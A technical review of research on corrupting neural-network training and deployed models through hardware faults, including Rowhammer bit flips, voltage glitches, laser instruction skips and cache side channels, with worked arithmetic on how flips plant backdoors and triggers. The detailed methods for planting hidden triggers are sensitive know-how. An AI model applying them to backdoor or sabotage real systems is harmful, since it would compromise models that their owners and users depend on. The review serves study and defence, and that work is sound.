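# Manipulating model training through hardware faults and side channels

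## How a hardware fault can reach a model in training

Training a machine-learning model means adjusting a large set of numbers, its weights, until the model does its task well. An attacker can corrupt training by poisoning the data or altering the code, and most defences watch those two. But training also depends on hardware. Processors occasionally produce a wrong result and memory chips occasionally lose a bit, and an attacker can cause both kinds of fault deliberately. Such faults might let an attacker change what a model learns without altering the data or code. In *FooBaR*, Breier, Hou and colleagues (2021) asked whether faults during training could bias a model so that an attacker can exploit it after deployment without causing any more faults. They knew of no earlier published work that used faults to attack training, as earlier fault attacks had targeted trained models.

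Most of these faults are transient, meaning temporary hardware errors that do not damage the device. The program may still keep the wrong value after the device recovers, depending on where in the training step the error occurs.

### What a training step keeps and what it throws away

Training proceeds in steps, often many thousands of them, each on a small batch of examples. In the forward pass the model computes its predictions layer by layer; the intermediate numbers are its activations. A loss function compares the predictions with the right answers and returns one number, which is larger the worse the predictions are. The backward pass then works out the gradient, which gives for every weight how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. Finally the optimizer moves each weight a short distance against its gradient. In the simplest case

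w(t+1) = w(t) − ηg(t),

where w(t) is the weight at step t, g(t) is its gradient, and η is the learning rate, a small number such as 0.001.

After each training step, the program discards most of the data it used, including the batch, the activations, the loss and (in the simple case) the gradients. The next step replaces them. The values that carry over between steps are called the persistent training state. They are the weights, the running averages that many optimizers keep for each weight and, in some image models, the running statistics of the normalization layers.

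A bit flip changes a stored 0 to a 1, or a 1 to a 0, without any program writing it. If a flip changes a stored weight w(t) by d, the next training step computes the gradient g′(t) at w(t) + d and writes back w(t) + d − ηg′(t), where η is the learning rate. The new weight includes all of d, and the program has no record of the correct value. If a flip in an activation distorts the gradient g(t) by e, the new weight is w(t) − η(g(t) + e), so only ηe reaches the stored weight. With η = 0.001, a flip that doubles a stored weight of 0.01 shifts it by 0.01, while a fault that doubles a gradient of 0.01 shifts the weight by 0.00001. However, a distorted activation usually disturbs the gradients of many weights at once, and an attacker may be able to repeat the fault.

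Omidi, Tahmasivand and colleagues (2026), in *Faults That Fortify*, wrote the update in this second form and tested it on a real graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that does most training. They trained small image classifiers from start to finish at the lowest supply voltage at which training would complete, so that any arithmetic operation might come out wrong. The errors were untargeted, and nearly all were tiny. The models still reached full accuracy, and they resisted adversarial inputs (images altered to fool a classifier) better than models trained at normal voltage.

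How d changes after the flip depends on the loss. Near a good value w*, the loss as a function of one weight is roughly a bowl, (h/2)(w − w*)², with gradient h(w − w*), so each update multiplies the displacement by (1 − ηh). The error soon disappears if the bowl is steep, but stays if the bowl is flat, because h is then close to zero. Training therefore repairs errors that raise the loss on its own data, and may leave others alone. This matters for backdoors, which are behaviours planted in a model that appear only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. Clean training data do not contain the trigger, so the loss does not directly penalize the planted behaviour.

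Further training cannot correct some errors, whatever the data. Slooff, Etim and colleagues (2026), in *Fault Injection Attacks on Q-Learning*, disturbed the voltage and clock of a microcontroller while it ran Q-learning, a method in which an agent learns a score for each action in each situation. Each update kept 30 per cent of the old score, so a finite error shrank every time the agent revisited the entry, but an infinite one stayed infinite. To test recovery, they took a version of the agent with 64 weights and wrote in bad values of the sizes that the hardware faults had produced. Of 91 finite values, 68 left the agent's behaviour optimal, and it recovered from the other 23 in a median of three episodes. Of 39 infinities and NaNs ("not a number", the result of undefined arithmetic), 30 changed the behaviour, and the agent had not recovered from 28 of those after 600 episodes. In a simulated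 traffic-light controller, one infinite value multiplied the accumulated waiting time of vehicles by 148 while corrupting under 4 per cent of the table.

The optimizer's averages are a less obvious target. Adam, a widely used optimizer, keeps two per weight: m, an average of recent gradients, and v, an average of their squares. Apart from a correction that matters only early in a run, Adam moves the weight by ηm/(√v + ε) at each step, where η is the learning rate and ε prevents division by zero. If a bit flip makes v very large, this quotient falls almost to zero and that one weight quietly stops learning. At a common setting, v keeps 99.9 per cent of its value each step, so it halves in about 700 steps. A v inflated by 2^128, the largest factor a single flip can produce, needs about 89,000 steps to come back down, and an infinite v never does.

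A flip that enlarges m instead pushes the weight hard for some tens of steps. A corrupted gradient is milder than either, at least at first, because it enters both averages. However large the gradient is, as long as its square stays finite, the weight moves by only about three times the learning rate on that step, and the enlarged v soon holds it nearly still. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) reports the extreme case in a small language model. With gradient clipping, the usual cap on the overall size of the gradient, switched off, a single corrupted gradient drove v to infinity and stalled the run.

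Even an ordinary, finite change in v can change how a model learns later. *Matched Specialization, Different Adaptation* (2026) describes an experiment on pairs of models that shared an ancestor but had different training histories. Swapping only v between the models in a pair, while leaving their weights in place, reversed which one responded more strongly to ten further updates. Swapping m had almost no effect.

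### What one flipped bit does to a number

The size of d depends on which bit flips. *Terminal Brain Damage* (Hong, Frigo and colleagues, 2019) explains this using the standard 32-bit floating-point format, which works like scientific notation in base 2. One bit holds the sign, eight hold the exponent, and 23 hold the mantissa, the digits of the number. The exponent field stores the true exponent plus 127. The weight 0.01 is 1.28 × 2^−7, so its exponent field contains 120, or 01111000 in binary.

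Flipping a mantissa bit changes a number by half its size at most, and usually by far less. Turning an exponent bit from 0 to 1 adds that bit's place value to the exponent, and the effect climbs quickly:

| Exponent bit turned from 0 to 1 | Added to the exponent | Value multiplied by | 0.01 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| lowest | 1 | 2 | 0.02 |
| second lowest | 2 | 4 | 0.04 |
| third lowest | 4 | 16 | 0.16 |
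| highest | 128 | 2^128 | about 3.4 × 10^36 |

The four bits in between are already 1 in this number, as they are in every number between roughly 0.008 and 2. Flipping one of them divides the weight by 256 or more, which leaves it close to zero, and a network can usually tolerate losing one weight. A single flip can therefore make a weight of ordinary size up to 16 times larger or enormously larger, with nothing in between.

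A fault that changes a weight to around 10^36 is easy to notice. The weight feeds enormous values into the following layers, some of which are likely to exceed what the format can hold, and the loss jumps or becomes NaN almost at once. A change from 0.01 to 0.02 in one weight among millions would be indistinguishable from the normal variation in loss between batches, and a change to 0.16 probably would be too.

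The results of fault injections by Altenbernd and colleagues fit this arithmetic. They trained a 60-million-parameter language model for 1,000 steps in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with the same eight exponent bits, and flipped one bit position at a time in numbers entering the matrix multiplications. Flips in the sign, the mantissa and the three lowest exponent bits left the final loss within its normal variation. Flips in the next two exponent bits, which scale a number by factors of 256 and 65,536, raised the loss measurably, and flips in the top three produced NaN. These flips affected the computation and were not stored directly, so the thresholds for a flipped weight may differ.

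Bit flips that greatly change a parameter's value can badly damage a finished model. Hong and colleagues examined 19 image classifiers and found that in most of them, roughly half of the parameters had at least one bit that, when flipped alone, cut accuracy by more than a tenth. The dangerous flips mostly made positive weights huge. Negative weights were safer because the usual activation function turns negative outputs into zero; in a variant whose activation function let negative outputs through, 99 per cent of the parameters were vulnerable. An attacker who wants to stay unnoticed has little use for such flips during training, and has to find flips that make smaller changes but still affect the model.

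### How an attacker causes a fault

Rowhammer flips bits in DRAM, a computer's main memory, which holds each bit as charge in a tiny cell. The charge leaks, so the chip refreshes every cell at regular intervals. The cells sit in rows, and reading any cell activates its whole row. According to *SoK*, an overview of fault injection by Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), repeatedly activating a row makes cells in neighbouring rows leak faster. Some lose their charge before the next refresh, so their bits flip although no program wrote to them. Rowhammer is the only method in the overview that needs nothing but software. It requires co-residence, meaning that the attacker's program runs on the same physical machine as the victim's, for instance as another customer of the same cloud. Only some cells flip, so the attacker also needs luck or skill to get the target value onto one of them. Many servers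 use memory with error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits that typically let the memory repair one flip in a protected block and report two, but three or more can get past it.

Voltage and clock glitches disrupt the calculation instead. A signal has to pass through a chain of logic gates and settle before the next tick of the chip's clock, when the circuit records it. A dip in the supply voltage slows the gates, and a shortened clock cycle gives them less time. Either way, the circuit may record the signal before it settles. Liu and colleagues cite experiments in which the two methods produced identical faults. The equipment costs about $50 to $600, but a voltage dip is hard to aim because it reaches the whole chip. A laser can target a single bit, but it costs from $500 to more than $50,000, and the attacker has to open the chip's package first.

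These methods normally require physical access to the device, so they suit attacks on robots or drones better than attacks on data centres. Even with the microcontroller on their bench, Slooff and colleagues had its software emit a signal to time each glitch, which a real victim's device would not do. One exception to the need for physical access is *Lightning* (2021), which showed that software on the host computer could push the voltage and clock frequency of Nvidia GPUs outside their safe range. The survey *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024) reports that some vendors have disabled the software interfaces that make this possible.

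A side channel is information that leaks through timing, cache use, power or memory traffic instead of through a program's output. It does not cause faults, but it can help an attacker, mainly in deciding when to induce one. *DeepVenom*, by Cai, Chowdhuryy and colleagues, describes a backdoor attack that uses Rowhammer during fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a narrower task. The paper assumes that the attacker can detect the start of a fine-tuning iteration from traces in the processor's cache. The attack needs only a rough estimate of progress.

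### What the attacker may want

An attacker's easiest aim is to ruin a training run. Flipping one high exponent bit in almost any weight may be enough. The victim will notice, restart from a checkpoint (a saved copy of the persistent state) and lose the work done since it was saved. *The Weight of a Bit* (2026), a study of faults in embedded models, observes that an attacker who only wants to deny service usually has simpler means, such as cutting the power.

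Degrading a model quietly is hard because training tolerates a lot of noise. Omidi and colleagues trained models on an undervolted GPU that made errors throughout whole runs, and the models were no less accurate. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) reports that permanent GPU defects, which can add a small systematic error to each update, degraded some runs without crashing them or consistently producing NaNs. The contrast suggests that errors degrade a model quietly when they keep pushing updates in the same direction, or when they stay in persistent state where the loss does not correct them. An attacker who can cause only transient faults would have to repeat them or target them well. Hardware can also degrade a model without an attacker through silent data corruption, in which a wrong result raises no error.

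The hardest aim is to plant behaviour the attacker has chosen. The model must still work on ordinary inputs, or its owner will discard it. *ObfusBFA* (2025) defines a targeted bit-flip attack as one that changes predictions for particular inputs, such as those containing a trigger, while predictions for the rest stay correct. Researchers measure such attacks by the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the attacker's chosen output. Random faults will not plant chosen behaviour, because the attacker has to know which values to disturb, and that takes some knowledge of the model.

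### Why the moment of the fault matters

A deployed model uses its weights without changing them. If Rowhammer flips bits in those weights in memory, the copy on disk stays intact, and Cai and colleagues point out that reloading it undoes the attack. The owner can automate this by comparing the weights in memory with a stored fingerprint and restoring them when the two differ. A glitch in the calculation is even shorter-lived. When Slooff and colleagues disturbed their agent after training, it took a wrong action, but its stored scores did not change.

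Checking the weights against a known fingerprint doesn't work during training, because no good copy of the final weights exists yet. The weights are supposed to change at every step, so a changed fingerprint doesn't indicate a fault. If the effect of a fault survives to the end of the run, the program saves it in the final weights, and any fingerprint taken then will match the altered model. Every later copy will contain the alteration, even on machines that never had a fault. Restoring a checkpoint from before the fault would remove the alteration, but someone would have to suspect a fault and know roughly when it happened.

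Although a fault injected during training can persist in the model, it is harder to plan than one at inference. At inference the weights are fixed, so someone with a copy of the model can compute in advance which bits to flip. During training the weights keep changing, and Cai and colleagues had to work without knowing the victim's exact values at the moment of the flip. Later training can also gradually erase the planted behaviour. Even if the clean data never contains the trigger, the weights that respond to it also process ordinary inputs, so training on those inputs keeps changing them.

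## Simulated faults in activations: FooBaR, the feature-map attack and DeepBaR

A fault in an activation can affect the weights only through the gradient. But if the same fault keeps appearing with the same label, the model learns to associate the two. FooBaR, DeepBaR and a 2022 attack on feature maps all rely on this. All three achieved high success rates, but only with faults that the researchers simulated in software.

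### Forcing activations to zero

FooBaR targets the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a common activation function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The physical evidence for its fault comes from an earlier experiment, *DeepLaser*, in which Breier, Hou and colleagues (2018) opened the package of an 8-bit microcontroller and fired a laser at the chip while it ran a 41-neuron network. The network was making predictions, not training. A well-timed pulse made the processor skip one instruction, and the ReLU returned zero for a neuron that should have been active. The chip sent the laser a timing signal whenever the activation function started. The researchers injected only one fault per run and simulated every result that needed several.

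For FooBaR, Breier and colleagues wrote their own training code, which replaced the outputs of chosen ReLUs with zero. They used MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits, and a network with hidden layers of 128, 64 and 32 neurons. The attacker picks a target digit, say 8. For a random half of the training images showing an 8, the code zeroed chosen ReLUs in the first hidden layer. It processed all other images normally.

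Suppose the attacker zeroes all 128 activations. The second layer computes Wh + b, where h is the list of activations, W holds the layer's weights and b its biases, the constants added to each neuron's input. When h is zero, only b remains and no information about the image gets through, but the image is still labeled 8. The gradient for W is proportional to h, so it is also zero. Training can only adjust b and the later layers, and it does so until the network outputs 8 when the first layer's activations are all zero. If the attacker zeroes only some of the neurons, the network can learn to associate zeros in those neurons with an 8.

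After training, the attacker needs an image that silences the same neurons without a fault. Neuron j adds up the pixels x, multiplied by its weights w_j, and a bias b_j. The ReLU returns zero whenever the total is zero or less, so the attacker looks for an image that satisfies

x · w_j + b_j ≤ 0 for every attacked neuron j.

These are linear inequalities, which a standard solver took between five seconds and a minute to solve for each image. An all-black image nearly satisfies them, but the model's owner could easily block it, so Breier and colleagues also required the image to resemble an icon, such as a plane. The solver produced noisy versions of the icons, called "fooling images", so FooBaR has no fixed trigger. Its attack success rate is the share of these images that the model assigns to the target digit.

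They trained 100 such models, one for each combination of ten target digits and ten fractions of the layer. With as few as 25 neurons attacked, a fifth of the layer, success rates ranged from 60 to 100 per cent. Accuracy on ordinary digits stayed between 96.9 and 98 per cent, compared with about 97.3 per cent without faults. The solver failed on 34 of 1,200 images. They tested each model on only twelve fooling images, so a single image changes its success rate by about eight percentage points.

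The researchers also made fooling images for models trained without faults. In most cases, the model classified no more than half of the twelve images as the same digit. But when the images had to silence the whole layer, it classified all twelve as the same digit. The researchers argue that low confidence still distinguishes clean models from attacked ones, so they propose that owners make fooling images for their own model and retrain it if it assigns many of them to one class with high confidence. But most of the confidence values reported for clean models are below 0.1, which is impossible for the most likely of ten classes if confidence means probability, so it is unclear what the values measure.

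In a second network, five small filters scanned the image, and each filter fed 196 ReLUs. The attack targeted only the digit 8. With one filter silenced, eight of twelve images fooled the model, and with two silenced, all twelve did. With three or more silenced, the backdoor was unusable because the solver found no image. The filters read overlapping pixels, so their constraints conflicted.

### Data poisoning inside the network

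In ordinary data poisoning, the attacker adds a trigger to some of the training images. FooBaR does much the same to the activations of a layer inside the network. Let φ be the part of the network that turns an image x into the activations of the attacked layer, and g the part that turns those activations into a prediction. The training examples for g are pairs (φ(x), y), where y is the label. A fault changes φ(x) for some images of the target class, and g learns from the altered pairs as it would from any others. A poisoned image that produced the same activations would have the same effect on g.

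Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues used this equivalence directly in *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* (2026). For a tenth of the training samples, they overwrote one activation during the forward pass and changed the label to the target class. The resulting models classified every test image as the target class when that activation had the planted value, and otherwise worked normally. The attacker controlled the training software and used hardware faults only after deployment, triggering the backdoor with electromagnetic pulses or voltage glitches on a microcontroller.

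FooBaR needs no false labels, because its faults affect only images that belong to the target class. The data on disk also stay clean. *ROBBIN* (2026), a paper on a Rowhammer attack against deployed models, notes that inspecting the dataset can expose poisoned examples. Inspecting the dataset after an attack on activations would reveal nothing wrong.

Data poisoning is much less work, though. A poisoner edits some files once and knows the trigger in advance. An attacker using faults must repeat the disturbance whenever suitable examples come up and find an input that reproduces it. Such an input may not exist, as with the three-filter attack. Breier and colleagues acknowledge that software could plant the same backdoor, and an attacker who can alter the training code doesn't need hardware faults.

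### Flipping bits in feature maps

*On the Feasibility of Training-time Trojan Attacks through Hardware-based Faults in Memory* (Cai, Zhang and Yao, 2022) simulates Rowhammer bit flips instead of skipped instructions. The attack targets the feature map, a convolutional layer's output for one image. A feature map consists of several grids, called channels, each of which records where in the image a particular visual pattern occurs. The attack flips one bit per channel whenever the network processes a chosen image of the target class.

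Most feature-map values lie between −1 and 1. Bit flips in the sign or mantissa changed them too little for the network to learn the disturbance, while flips near the top of the exponent ruined training. The researchers found an exponent bit that avoided both problems by trial and error. The disturbance leaves most of the feature map intact, so the network could still recognize the image from the rest, but it learns the disturbance anyway, presumably because using a signal that appears only with the target label is an easy way to reduce the loss.

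They took networks already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and fine-tuned them for ten epochs, or passes through the data. They used either CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten classes, or SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. One image in each batch of 64 received the faults.

| Data | Network | Accuracy after attack (%) | Accuracy lost (points) | Attack success rate (%) |
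|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | VGG16 | 92.9 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | AlexNet | 90.8 | 0.2 | 99.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | SqueezeNet | 85.0 | 2.8 | 100.0 |
| SVHN | VGG13 | 94.2 | 0.2 | 100.0 |
| SVHN | ResNet18 | 95.1 | −0.1 | 100.0 |

The average success rate was 99.98 per cent, and the average accuracy loss was 0.60 points. Nearly all of the loss came from SqueezeNet, by far the smallest of the five networks. In a separate test, VGG16 still learned the disturbance when the researchers attacked only one batch in ten, or one training image in 640.

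The attacker has to search for an image pattern that triggers the backdoor. Because each feature-map value depends on a limited patch of the image, the attacker can concentrate on that patch, here 22 × 22 pixels or about 1 per cent of the image. The attacker tries black and white for each pixel and keeps whichever makes the deployed model more confident in the target class. Three rounds take about 2,900 queries. On a model trained without faults, the same search produced a pattern that worked less than 25 per cent of the time, so most of the attack's success comes from the faults.

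Cai and colleagues ran physical tests on DDR3 memory modules, an older type of DRAM, but did not flip bits in a real training run. The basic attack requires dozens of memory pages with a weak cell in the same position, and the tests indicated that less vulnerable modules may not have enough such pages. They therefore repeated the simulation on VGG16 and AlexNet with up to 64 different positions, and the success rate hardly changed.

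### Attacking larger image models

FooBaR's solver works only on the first hidden layer, because the constraints for later layers are no longer linear. Martínez-Mejía, Solano and colleagues (2024), in *DeepBaR*, removed this limit by building the fooling images with gradient descent. Starting from a copy x′ of an ordinary image x, they adjusted the pixels to reduce

L(x′) = Σ H(a_n(x′)) + 1 − SSIM(x′, x).

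Here a_n(x′) are the activations in the attacked layer, and H is a penalty that grows as an activation moves away from zero. SSIM measures visual similarity and equals 1 when two images are identical. The first term pushes the layer's activations toward zero, and the second keeps the image looking the same. The target class does not appear in the formula, so the procedure makes the model output that class only if the model already associates near-zero activations in this layer with it.

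The researchers took three networks trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and fine-tuned them on the same data. For 90 per cent of the images in a target class, they set every ReLU output in one layer to zero. They attacked early, middle and deep layers in separate runs and averaged the results over three target classes (great grey owl, goose and French bulldog).

| Network | Epochs | Success rate, early layer (%) | Middle layer (%) | Deep layer (%) |
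|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 1 | 6.94 | 45.96 | 98.30 |
| ResNet-50 | 1 | 7.18 | 46.39 | 70.35 |
| ResNet-50 | 10 | 13.89 | 77.87 | 97.94 |
| DenseNet-121 | 1 | not tested | not tested | 3.80 |
| DenseNet-121 | 10 | not tested | not tested | 88.94 |

Deep layers probably work best because early activations follow the pixels closely, so it is hard to suppress them without visibly changing the image. The DenseNet-121 result is weaker than it appears because none of its successful images gave the target class a probability above 10 per cent. An owner could block them all by rejecting low-confidence answers. On VGG-19, nearly all the successful images exceeded 10 per cent. The attack also worked when the researchers started from paintings instead of ImageNet photographs, with deep-layer success rates of 94 to almost 100 per cent in the best run for each network.

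VGG-19's accuracy fell from 72.38 to 72.33 per cent. ResNet-50's fell from 76.13 to 74.47 per cent after one epoch and to 75.18 after ten. DenseNet-121 lost about one point after one epoch and nothing after ten. These figures compare attacked models with the originals, not with models fine-tuned in the same way without faults, so they do not isolate the effect of the attack. Overall accuracy could also stay high despite serious damage to the target class. The test set has 1,000 classes of equal size, so a model that misclassified every image in one class would lose at most 0.1 points. FooBaR's evaluation did measure accuracy for each class and found no visible difference.

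*DeepBaR* compares its results with DeepVenom, the attack on stored weights by Cai and colleagues. It reports success rates of 97.4 and 97.0 per cent for DeepVenom, slightly below DeepBaR's best results on VGG-19 and ResNet-50. It notes in the table that the comparison is not fully fair, since DeepVenom's figures come from the smaller VGG-16 and ResNet-18. DeepVenom also used real bit flips, so a one-point advantage for a simulated attack means little. DeepBaR has a clearer advantage in that its changes to an image are hard to see, whereas DeepVenom's trigger is a coloured patch covering almost a tenth of the picture.

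DeepBaR's attacker also needs the finished model's weights to compute gradients. Someone with those weights can often make an unmodified model misclassify an image as a chosen class by slightly changing its pixels, without any hardware fault. *DeepBaR* compares its attack with one that altered only the inputs and succeeded more than 99 per cent of the time. That attack left more visible noise and needed extra models and training data, but it did not use the victim's weights. The paper does not compare DeepBaR with an input attack that uses them, so it does not establish what an attacker with the weights would gain from the faults. FooBaR has a milder version of the same problem, because its attacker must recover about 19,600 weights to exploit 25 neurons, with one weight per pixel for each neuron.

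As a countermeasure, Martínez-Mejía and colleagues propose adversarial training, in which the owner adds fooling images with their correct labels to the training data. They tried it on one VGG-19 model with the owl as target. After fine-tuning on 1,000 fooling images and 34,745 ordinary ones, the attack's success rate dropped to 5.33 per cent. The ordinary images may have caused part of the drop, as they report no run without the fooling images. The owner would also need to know or guess which layer to silence when making the fooling images.

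### What the attacker would have to know and do

All three papers borrow their physical evidence from settings far removed from the training runs they simulate.

| Attack | Simulated fault | Physical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| FooBaR | A skipped instruction sets a ReLU output to zero | Laser experiment on an 8-bit microcontroller during prediction |
| Feature-map attack | Rowhammer flips one bit per channel | Earlier Rowhammer research and tests of DDR3 modules |
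| DeepBaR | Skipped instructions set a whole layer to zero | The same laser experiment, plus earlier attacks that caused instruction skips by manipulating voltage or frequency |

An attacker would first have to know when the target class is being processed. FooBaR assumes that the attacker can watch the training inputs. Cai and colleagues assume that the attacker can disturb the feature maps of images with one label without knowing anything about the dataset, but they do not explain how. Training programs normally shuffle their data. If the attacker disturbed images at random, nine out of ten on CIFAR-10 would belong to other classes, as would 999 out of 1,000 on ImageNet. The disturbance would not be correlated with the target class, and the network would learn to ignore it.

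This is harder with batches, because a GPU normally applies the ReLU to all the images in a batch in one operation. A fault that disabled the operation would also affect images of other classes. To target only the owl images, the attacker would have to know their positions in the batch and confine the fault to them.

These attacks also need a very large number of faults. MNIST has about 6,000 training images per digit, so disturbing half of them in 25 neurons takes about 75,000 skipped instructions per epoch. The last convolutional layers of VGG-19 each produce about 100,000 activations per image, so DeepBaR needs more than 100 million skips per epoch to zero one of these layers for 90 per cent of the roughly 1,300 images in an ImageNet class. The feature-map attack on VGG16 needs 64 flips per batch, or about 500,000 over ten epochs of CIFAR-10, and about 50,000 if the attacker targets only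 one batch in ten. By comparison, DeepVenom, which changes stored weights, needs between 11 and 49 flips in total.

The figures for skipped instructions assume one fault per activation, as in the laser experiment. A single fault in a GPU's control logic might silence many activations at once, but neither FooBaR nor DeepBaR offers evidence for this. Hommes and colleagues list 17 earlier physical fault attacks on neural networks, none of them on a GPU. The targets were microcontrollers, reprogrammable chips and one small AI accelerator.

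In their own measurements on microcontrollers running small image classifiers, electromagnetic pulses made the intended change to a feature map in 6 to 20 per cent of attempts, and voltage glitches did so in nearly all. Precise faults in activations are therefore possible on a simple chip, at least when its software signals the right moment, as it did in these experiments. But the training attacks need thousands of successful faults, each on the right image, while an attacker who only wants to set off an existing backdoor needs one and can keep trying.

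Failed attempts can also crash the chip. If one attempt in 10,000 crashed the machine, the 75,000 faults of FooBaR's 25-neuron attack would cause about seven crashes per epoch, and the owner would surely investigate. The training loss is less likely to reveal the attack. DeepBaR disturbs only about 0.09 per cent of the training images, so even if the model did no better than guessing on all of them, the average loss would rise by about 0.006. Recording the loss separately for each class would reveal more, because the target class would stand out until the model had learned the disturbance.

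Once the model is trained, the owner may also run a backdoor detector. Both FooBaR and *DeepBaR* argue that detectors designed for poisoned data do not protect against their attacks, but neither reports testing one. Hommes and colleagues tried four detectors on their CIFAR-10 models. Three caught a trigger in the pixels, one caught a trigger in the first convolutional layer, and none caught one in the second. Their attacker sets off the backdoor with a fault and never has to change the image. The 2022 feature-map attack, by contrast, ends with a small, fixed pattern in the image, which several of these detectors search for.

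The backdoor may also fade if the owner keeps training after the faults stop. Breier and colleagues expect retraining without faults to remove the attacker's control over FooBaR's model. Cai and colleagues kept injecting faults until the end of training, so their near-perfect success rates do not show whether the backdoor would survive further training on clean data.

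## From simulated bit flips to flips in real memory

Unlike a simulation, which can flip any bit of a model, Rowhammer can flip only the bits that lie on weak memory cells, and the attacker cannot choose where those cells are. Tol, Islam and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models*, applied this limit to several backdoor attacks that worked well in software, and nearly all of them failed. They then designed an attack that respects the limit and carried it out on real memory.

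Their attack changes the weights of a finished model after its owner has loaded it, so reloading the model removes the backdoor. Three later attacks, OneFlip, ROBBIN and BridgeHammer, also target finished models. The limits of these attacks matter for training too, because the weights of a model in training may be stored in the same kind of memory.

### Which bits an attacker can flip

Tol and colleagues hammered 128 megabytes of DDR3 memory and recorded 381,962 flips, which is 0.036 per cent of the cells. About half of the flips turned a 1 into a 0, and the rest turned a 0 into a 1. They assume that each weak cell flips in only one direction, so an attacker who needs to turn a 0 into a 1 cannot use a cell that flips the other way. The number of flips also varies between chips. The operating system hands out memory in 4-kilobyte pages of 32,768 bits each. Across 20 DDR3 and DDR4 chips (DDR4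 is the newer type), the average number of flips per page ranged from about 1 to 109, and it was below four on 12 of the chips.

The same memory cells tend to flip again, so an attacker can map them in advance. The attacker can influence which physical page receives a given part of the model, but cannot move the contents within the page. To flip the 5,000th bit of a page of weights, the attacker needs a physical page whose 5,000th cell flips in the right direction.

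A small calculation gives the chance of finding one. Suppose the attacker has mapped 128 megabytes, or 32,768 pages, and can place the page of weights on any of them. Suppose also that each page has 12 weak cells, close to the measured average, with six for each direction, and that their positions are random and independent. A given page then has the right cell with probability 6/32,768, and the chance that at least one page has it is

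1 − (1 − 6/32,768)^32,768 ≈ 1 − e^−6 ≈ 99.8 per cent.

If the attacker needs two particular bits on the same page to turn from 0 to 1, the probability for each page is (6/32,768) × (5/32,767), and the chance of finding a suitable page drops to about 0.09 per cent. If the attacker needs three, the chance of finding one is about one in nine million.

Tol and colleagues give higher figures, 3 per cent for two bits and 0.003 per cent for three. They assume that every page has 34 weak cells, the number they report for a single page, and their simplified formula allows any weak cell to flip in either direction. Both calculations imply that an attacker can count on only one chosen flip per page.

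Even that is optimistic for a sparse chip. With two weak cells per page, one for each direction, the chance of finding a given bit is 63 per cent, and the chance of finding ten given bits, each on a different page, is about 1 per cent. Mapping a gigabyte would raise the chance of finding all ten to over 99 per cent, but would take about twelve and a half hours at the speed Tol and colleagues report, which is 94 minutes for 128 megabytes.

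### Building the limits into the search

Their attack searches for the bit flips and the trigger together. For a small set of images x, it looks for a weight change Δθ and a trigger Δx that reduce

(1 − α) · loss(f(x, θ + Δθ), y) + α · loss(f(x + Δx, θ + Δθ), t).

Here f is the model, θ its original weights, y the correct label and t the attacker's target label. The first term keeps the model accurate on ordinary images, and the second pushes it to classify triggered images as t. In the experiments α was 0.5, so the two terms counted equally.

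An unrestricted search would change far too many bits, often on the same page. So Tol and colleagues divide the weights into one group for each flip they want, with each group covering at least one whole page. In each group, the search may change only the weight with the largest gradient.

The method also reduces each change to a single bit at regular intervals. The weights are 8-bit integers, a compact format common in deployed models. Suppose, using four bits for brevity, that the search would change a weight from 13 (1101 in binary) to 10 (1010). Three bits differ, so the method flips only the highest one, and the weight becomes 9 (1001). The loss jumps after each reduction, and the search then adjusts the weights and the trigger to lower it.

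The search doesn't use the map of weak cells. With only one flip per page, a match is likely enough that the attacker can look for suitable pages afterwards.

Tol and colleagues tested the method on ResNet-20, a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, whose weights take up 2.2 million bits on 69 memory pages. For comparison, they took the flips that other methods selected and kept only those that were possible in the mapped memory. Where several flips fell on the same page, they kept the one with the largest gradient.

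| Method | Flips wanted | Success with all of them (%) | Flips available | Success with those (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet, which places no limit on the weights it changes | 172,891 | 99.98 | 33 | 2.63 |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 2,238 | 97.10 | 1 | 2.90 |
| TBT | 44 | 95.43 | 1 | 4.71 |
| New search without the single-bit step | 22 | 99.55 | 5 | 14.40 |
| Full new search | 10 | 94.62 | 10 | 92.67 |

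The failure of *TBT* (2019) is the most informative, because that paper names Rowhammer as the way to carry out its attack. TBT changes only the last layer, which in ResNet-20 fits on one page, so all 44 flips must be on that page.

The full search reached 91.24 per cent accuracy and a 94.62 per cent attack success rate before any hammering. On real memory, accuracy was 89.04 per cent and the attack success rate was 92.67 per cent. The untouched model's accuracy was 91.78 per cent. The paper's introduction attributes the higher pair of attack results to real Rowhammer, but its results table lists them under the software stage, and the abstract gives the lower pair.

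Larger models needed many more flips. ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet, needed 1,475, which would take about ten minutes of hammering at 0.4 seconds per flip. The attack succeeded on 96.2 per cent of triggered images, but the model's accuracy fell from 76.1 to 68.9 per cent. An owner who tested the model would probably notice the drop.

### Flips the attacker did not want

Hammering a page to flip a target bit can also flip other weak cells in that page. Tol and colleagues found extra flips on the more vulnerable DDR4 modules and used a gentler setting that reduced the extra flips to about four per target page. They judged the damage small because the model used integer weights. Flipping one bit of an 8-bit integer weight changes it by at most half of the integer's range, whereas flipping an exponent bit of a floating-point weight can make it many orders of magnitude larger.

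*Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) presents OneFlip, an attack on floating-point models that avoids the problem of matching many bits by flipping only one. The attacker looks in the last layer for a positive weight that a single exponent flip would raise to between 1 and 2, well above the other weights. In one example, the weight goes from 0.107 to 1.71. The attacker then designs a trigger that makes the neuron feeding this weight produce a very large output, so that the target class gets the highest score. In the paper's CIFAR-10 model, every class had at least 69 suitable weights, so an attacker who couldn't flip one could try another.

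Li and colleagues report an average success rate of 99.6 per cent and an average accuracy loss of 0.06 per cent. The attack needs both the bit flip and the trigger. On CIFAR-10, the trigger alone succeeded 14 per cent of the time and the flip alone 10 per cent, which is chance level for ten classes.

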